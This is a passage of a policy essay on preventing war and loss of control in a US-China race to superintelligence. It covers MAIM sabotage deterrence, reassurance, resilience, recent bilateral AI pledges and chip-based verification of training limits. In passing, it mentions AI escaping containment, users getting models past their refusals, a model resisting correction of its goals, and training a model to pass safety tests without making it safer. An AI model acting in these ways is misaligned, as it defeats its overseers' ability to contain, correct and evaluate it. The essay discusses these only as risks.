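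Arnold describes how mutual suspicion could make conflict more likely. A government that believes its rival is about to attack its AI project may attack first, and the rival can foresee this. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near-paranoid intensity.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on superintelligence itself. They argue that escalation is unavoidable if governments are rational and do not cooperate, so warnings, limited first steps and regular talks are better than an unplanned attack. In their view, MAIM has to last only some years, until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify.

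Even a few years may be difficult, because companies have good reasons to protect their models from spies and criminals. OpenAI took its most advanced training offline to keep the AI from escaping, and this may also make it harder for foreign hackers to get in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, MAIM would depend on threats of missile attack alone and would be dangerously unstable.

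Supporters of MAIM could ask companies to keep their security weaker, but that would also help thieves and terrorists. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient. Mazarr would combine resilience with promises not to attack.

### The effect on the risk of war

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three steps and estimates each of them:

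- There is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months.
- If that happens, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as intended. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to a larger war. One reader of the essay put the chance of success at about 60 per cent, but expected mostly cyberattacks and a delay of at most a few years. Another thought Chinese leaders were unlikely to fear superintelligence enough to risk a war over it.

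Some of the conditions for MAIM look achievable. Governments can tell each other which projects alarm them, build data centres away from cities and prepare cyberattacks that damage computers without killing anyone. They are much less likely to judge a rival's software accurately from outside, or to find an attack strong enough to stop a project but mild enough not to start a war.

Whether MAIM would reduce the danger depends on how likely a deliberate attack would be without it. Suppose MAIM halved the chance of a deliberate attack over a decade but added an 8 per cent chance of an attack after a false alarm. It would then reduce the overall chance of an attack only if the chance of a deliberate one without MAIM was above 16 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja think a conflict is very likely without such measures, so they can reasonably see MAIM as an improvement. Burdette and Demelash judged the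 probability of preventive war to be low, and if they are right, MAIM could easily increase the danger.

If Beijing would otherwise have bombed a data centre, MAIM could prevent a war by leading it to try hacking first. But a public commitment to sabotage could also push Beijing into a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided, because backing down would make its later threats less believable. Since neither Beijing nor Washington yet appears close to attacking the other's AI projects, adopting MAIM now would probably increase the risk of war, especially if the threats included missile strikes. The case for MAIM would be stronger if one government were already preparing to bomb its rival's data centres.

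## Mutual restraint, agreements and verification

A government can also make a catastrophe less likely by giving its rival less to fear. It can take some steps alone, such as limiting its own freedom to use a superintelligence. Other steps require an agreement, and the more an agreement forbids, the more each side has to verify.

### Convincing a rival that it would survive

Preventive attack appeals mainly to a government that expects its rival to crush it later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use its power to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling", even if AI made trampling easy. They doubt that AI will necessarily give anyone that much power, but China might attack because it believed the United States was about to get it.

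Partial reassurance can be enough. Beijing may doubt that superintelligence can bring a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, and that Washington would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. If Beijing thought each of these was 50 per cent likely given the ones before it, it would see a 12.5 per cent chance of all three happening. Measures that halved only the last probability would reduce that chance to about 6 per cent. If Beijing would risk a war at 10 per cent but not at 6, modest restraint would be enough. The restraint might also be needed only until China caught up.

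Reassuring Beijing is much harder if Beijing is sure the United States will win. Patell and Guest point out that a promise made today would have to hold after a huge shift in power, when today's penalties for breaking it might look trivial. Intentions can also change, because voters replace leaders and because holding so much power may change the leaders themselves.

### What it would cost to break a promise

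Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 from attacking China and lose 20 in reputation by breaking a public promise not to. It would make the promise and break it once it had superintelligence. Spending 30 on a gesture of goodwill would prove little, because the money would be gone whether or not the government attacked later. An aggressive government might even be more willing to spend it, since it has more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack by China in the meantime. The promise is credible only if the government would lose more than 100 by attacking and nothing by holding back.

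Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could create such a penalty by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked China. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, particularly if AI was making the United States vastly richer. A country strong enough to overpower China might also be able to take the chips back, although it would have to attack China and the host at the same time. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept this arrangement today.

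Smaller steps include appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The wording of such laws would matter. A 2014 bill, for example, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An hour-long attack by autonomous weapons might meet neither condition. New rules for AI-designed weapons could also alarm Beijing by suggesting that the United States would soon have them.

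Restraint by the US government may not be enough if foreign officials see American companies as part of the state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate the military value of AGI. But he notes that companies have strong reasons to exaggerate it to attract investment, and that they influence beliefs about AGI more than the government does.

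### AI that would refuse to attack

Delaney's idea is an AI that would not help its own government disempower other countries. This would be a much stronger restraint than a promise, because leaders could not undo it simply by changing their minds. A developer could begin by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model's specification, the document that describes how the model should behave.

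Patell and Guest give several reasons why this would not yet convince a rival. Users can often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. Anyone with a copy of the finished model can also retrain it cheaply to remove its refusals, so China would need evidence about every later version. It would also need evidence about whether the United States had a secret second model. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could use to design them.

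The model would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. This could make loss of control more likely, because developers want to be able to correct a model's goals when they find a mistake. A model that stops every future government from changing one of its goals might resist changes to a badly written goal just as firmly.

### Being able to absorb an attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would support this promise with better intelligence on Chinese AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, meaning the ability of its AI industry and the rest of society to keep working after an attack. Resilience would work like second-strike capability, leaving a rival with less to gain by striking.

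Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If so, there might be no single moment when a government had to attack or accept permanent defeat, and resilience would be a sensible answer to most of the danger. Resilience would help much less in an intelligence explosion, because a country could prepare its power grid for every known weapon and still be helpless against one that a superintelligence invented a month later.

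Frelinger and Mueller take a similar approach in their AGI Rideout strategy. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down, so Washington could start without China's consent. But a country that followed all of this advice could still lose control of an AI it had developed too quickly.

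Measures that make one country more resilient to attack can make it harder to reassure its rival. If the United States hid and hardened its data centres, China would find them harder to sabotage and might fear an American breakthrough more. Other measures, such as backup systems for hospitals and power grids, threaten nobody. Mueller also recommends getting better at identifying who is behind a covert attack, which would make retaliation against the wrong country less likely.

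### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Leaders in a crisis may have only minutes to act, which is too little time for reassurance that takes years to build. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players responding to an attack wanted to mobilise against China if it was responsible, but to ask for its help if the attacker was an escaped AI. A believable message from Beijing could have prevented a disastrous mistake.

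The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written summaries. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration.

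Trump and Xi revived the idea in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They went further during Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' published statements, which both describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name is not evidence that the two countries agreed to discuss AI far beyond human ability.

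Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two armed forces had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but had not yet done so.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the US and China to share testing methods and warn each other directly of serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning.

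Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the pledge once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering "major military actions". Voice of America reported that the pledge appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account, which the columnist Catherine Thorbecke quotes, said more vaguely that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

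| Meeting | What the leaders agreed | Source of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Written summaries from both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Written statements from both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | The armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication | China's published list |
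| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans will be involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's account on television |

None of these is a treaty, and none includes a way to check compliance.

### Whether the pledges would help in a crisis

Human control of nuclear weapons is meant to prevent a machine from starting a war that no leader wanted. Both countries can keep the Lima pledge without giving up anything they are known to want. But an inspector would find it very hard to confirm that no launch system could act on its own, and a frightened government could change the software during a crisis. The pledge also allows leaders to rely on AI to determine whether missiles are coming.

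The pledge Bessent described is broader and less precise. Ships already use automatic guns against incoming missiles because people react too slowly, so neither navy is likely to accept human approval of every shot. A pledge limited to "major" actions is more realistic, but each government could decide for itself what counts as major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

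An incident channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, provided someone answers and the other side believes the message. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused.

Getting the other government to believe a warning may be the bigger problem, because a government that had launched a cyberattack could also blame an escaped AI. Suppose Washington thinks an attack from China is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. It expects Beijing to report 90 per cent of accidents, but also to claim an accident in half of deliberate attacks. A message from Beijing claiming an accident would then raise Washington's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 to 64 per cent. If Beijing also sent technical records that it could fake in only 5 per cent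 of deliberate attacks, the estimate would rise to 95 per cent.

The two governments would therefore need to agree in advance on what evidence to send and which engineers would examine it. This is a smaller task than limiting AI, and they could begin with ordinary incidents, such as a model breaking into a foreign company's network.

### Joint research on safety

Sharing safety research, as Rendall and colleagues recommend, would address loss of control more directly. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a small step toward that.

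Sharing knowledge about controlling AI is difficult because the same knowledge can make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, grew out of alignment research and helped make chatbots commercially successful. Sharing a security test with another country may also reveal a weakness that country can exploit. A developer who knows the questions in a safety test can train a model to pass without making the model safer in other situations.

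Accident reports, tests for deception and shutdown methods seem easier to share than training methods. Mueller mentions a more ambitious option, joint AI projects between American and Chinese companies. He suggests that even an international project without China might reassure Beijing if Chinese leaders expected America's allies to restrain it. Sharing research would not slow a race by itself, and a government determined to finish first could ignore the results.

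### An AI cartel

In the same collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control will not work for AI. Civilian and military AI look much alike, so inspectors would have to examine algorithms, data and plans for using them. Inspecting a general-purpose AI could also reveal information about a country's tanks and banking system, which inspectors learn little about at a nuclear power station.

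Vaynman and Volpe therefore want to make military AI easier to recognise, an idea they take from Cold War rockets. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had chosen to protect the missiles in hardened underground silos while keeping space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

The proposed "AI cartel" would be a small group of leading states and companies that made similar choices for AI. Members might run military systems on separate chips and isolated networks, or mark them with a cryptographic watermark. They would share military AI only with countries that followed the same rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or to keep access to important markets.

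Clear markings could stop a government from mistaking a commercial data centre for a weapons project and attacking it. They would do less to catch cheating, because a country hiding a military system would leave off the watermark that identifies it as military. Inspectors would still have to examine ordinary systems, which is what the cartel was supposed to avoid.

Vaynman and Volpe also assume that no country will gain a long lead and that major breakthroughs will be fairly visible. The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026, which companies made with unreleased models, cast doubt on the second assumption. A superintelligence would make the problem worse, since the same system could run a hospital and plan an invasion. The cartel looks more useful for drones and warships than for a race to superintelligence.

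### Limits and moratoriums

A verified limit on superintelligence would address both the shift in power that might provoke an attack and the danger that humans lose control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. In 2026, proposals for limits included *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July, and the philosopher William MacAskill's plan for a global convention.

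Governments could write such a limit in several ways. A ceiling on the number of calculations used to train a model is fairly easy to define, but that number is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A ban on fully automated AI research would address the danger more directly, but it would be as hard to police as the same red line under MAIM. A moratorium would stop all work beyond some point, and governments would have to decide who could end it and on what evidence.

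The United States and China could begin with an agreement between themselves. They would soon need to include Taiwan, for its chip factories, and any country that hosted large data centres. A global convention could also give a voice to countries outside the race. But each new member could delay the agreement or shelter a secret project.

An AI treaty would face the same disputes over timing and punishment that helped to sink the Baruch Plan. If the only penalty for cheating were that the other parties could resume racing, a government might cheat whenever it thought it could win. If the penalty were an attack on the cheater's data centres, the treaty would carry much of the danger of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

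### How inspectors would check

Patell and Guest say a rival would need to know two things: that the AI systems it has been told about obey the rules, and that there are no other powerful systems. Inspectors could work towards establishing both in four steps.

1. **Count the chips.** Inspectors would record advanced chips as they left the factory, give each an owner and a location, and check a random sample later. If 1 per cent of a country's registered chips were missing, checking 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. This would not reveal chips that nobody had registered. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, because China is developing its own chips and, according to AsiaOne, has ordered few of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows it to buy.
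2. **Watch the power supply.** Large data centres need heavy electrical connections and give off a great deal of heat. Satellites, grid records and purchases of transformers and cooling equipment could all point to an unregistered one.
3. **Inspect the data centres.** Inspectors would compare the chips inside with the register. They would also look at the cables between them, because training a very large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, while answering customers' questions can be done in much smaller groups.
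4. **Check what the chips compute.** A developer could save copies of a model at regular points during training. Inspectors would pick some of these points at random, repeat the calculations that followed, and see whether they produced the next saved copy.

The last step is the least developed. It shows that the recorded training took place, but inspectors must also make sure that the same chips were not used for anything else. Future chips might enforce limits themselves or keep signed records of what they run. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that a flexible version of this technology could take several years to develop. The signatures would also need cryptography that the latest AI could not break.

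### A hidden training run

Suppose a country secretly wants to train a model that takes 10²⁷ calculations, which the treaty forbids. Its chips are similar to Nvidia's H100 and can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Training rarely uses chips at full speed, so each one manages 40 per cent of that. Including its share of the power for servers and cooling, each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts.

The number of chips needed is the total number of calculations divided by what one chip can do in the time available. One chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ calculations in 100 days, so the country needs about 289,000 chips to finish in that time. They would draw 405 megawatts, roughly as much as 340,000 American homes. The country could use fewer chips if it took longer.

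| Length of the training run | Chips today | Power today | Chips in four years | Power in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 289,000 | 405 MW | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 1 year | 79,000 | 111 MW | 980 | 1.4 MW |
| 3 years | 26,000 | 37 MW | 330 | 0.5 MW |

The right-hand columns assume that the computing needed for a model of the same ability falls by two-thirds every year, the rate that a reader of Delaney's essay estimated.

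If the country has 5 million chips and 1 per cent of them were never registered, those 50,000 chips could finish the forbidden run in about 19 months. They would draw 70 megawatts, less than 0.01 per cent of China's average electricity use, so national statistics would not reveal them and inspectors would have to find the building. A site of that size still needs a large grid connection and would probably give off enough heat for a satellite to detect, but the owner could place it beside an aluminium smelter that uses far more power.

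The country might do better to hide the run inside data centres that inspectors already know about. If it secretly used a tenth of its 5 million chips, the run would take only 58 days. No chips would be missing and power use need not change much. Inspectors therefore need some evidence of what the chips are doing, in addition to counting them and monitoring electricity.

### Better algorithms

The table shows how quickly better algorithms could weaken an agreement. To keep the limit on calculations equally strict, governments would have to cut it to a third of its previous level every year. Eventually the limit would affect universities and ordinary companies.

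However, a race requires chips for more than training a powerful model. If each of the 10,000 AI researchers that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine used eight chips continuously, running them all would take 80,000 chips and 112 megawatts, however little the original model cost to train. Developers also use a lot of computing power to test new algorithms, so a limit on chips should slow the algorithmic improvements that would weaken it.

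Even so, better algorithms would also reduce the computing power needed to run each copy. Verification based on chips could plausibly give governments years, but it is a poor basis for a permanent ban. They would have to use that time to learn how to control superintelligence or to find another way to verify compliance.

### Inspections and secrets

Vaynman and Volpe's objection applies most strongly to checking what chips compute. An inspector who could read a company's training records could copy its best ideas, and one who could see how a military used AI might find the military's weaknesses. Two governments that both wanted a limit could still refuse inspections because each expected to lose more from spying than it would gain from the agreement.

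Counting chips and measuring power use would reveal much less than inspecting code, so an agreement could begin with those checks. For more sensitive checks, a sealed machine could repeat the calculations and report only whether the results matched. American, Russian and international specialists developed similar devices for checking nuclear warheads between 1996 and 2002, though no treaty used them. Each side would have to trust that the other had not hidden anything in the machine, which is a serious engineering problem but a narrower one than persuading rivals to show each other their code.

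### Losing a lead

A country that pauses alone may lose its lead, and its lead can shrink even if both sides pause. Suppose the United States has ten units of computing power and China has one. If each adds two units a year during a three-year pause, the American advantage falls from ten to one to about 2.3 to one. A treaty could prevent this by also limiting new chips, but China would then have to accept permanent inferiority. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard in that position breaks the pause.

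Cheating threatens the leader less if inspectors catch it early. The hidden run with 50,000 chips takes about 19 months. If inspectors discovered it after six months, a country with 5 million chips would have 13 months to respond and could in principle do the same training in six days. It would not have to trust its rival completely, because it could still respond in time even if inspectors took months to find the run.

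If countries could restart AI development within days, each would be less afraid to join a pause. But a false report of cheating could then restart the race, with no time to make the resulting AI safe. Governments could slow a restart by storing chips away from the equipment that connects them. This would give leaders time to investigate a report of cheating, but a country that had kept the agreement would be slower to respond to a real violation.
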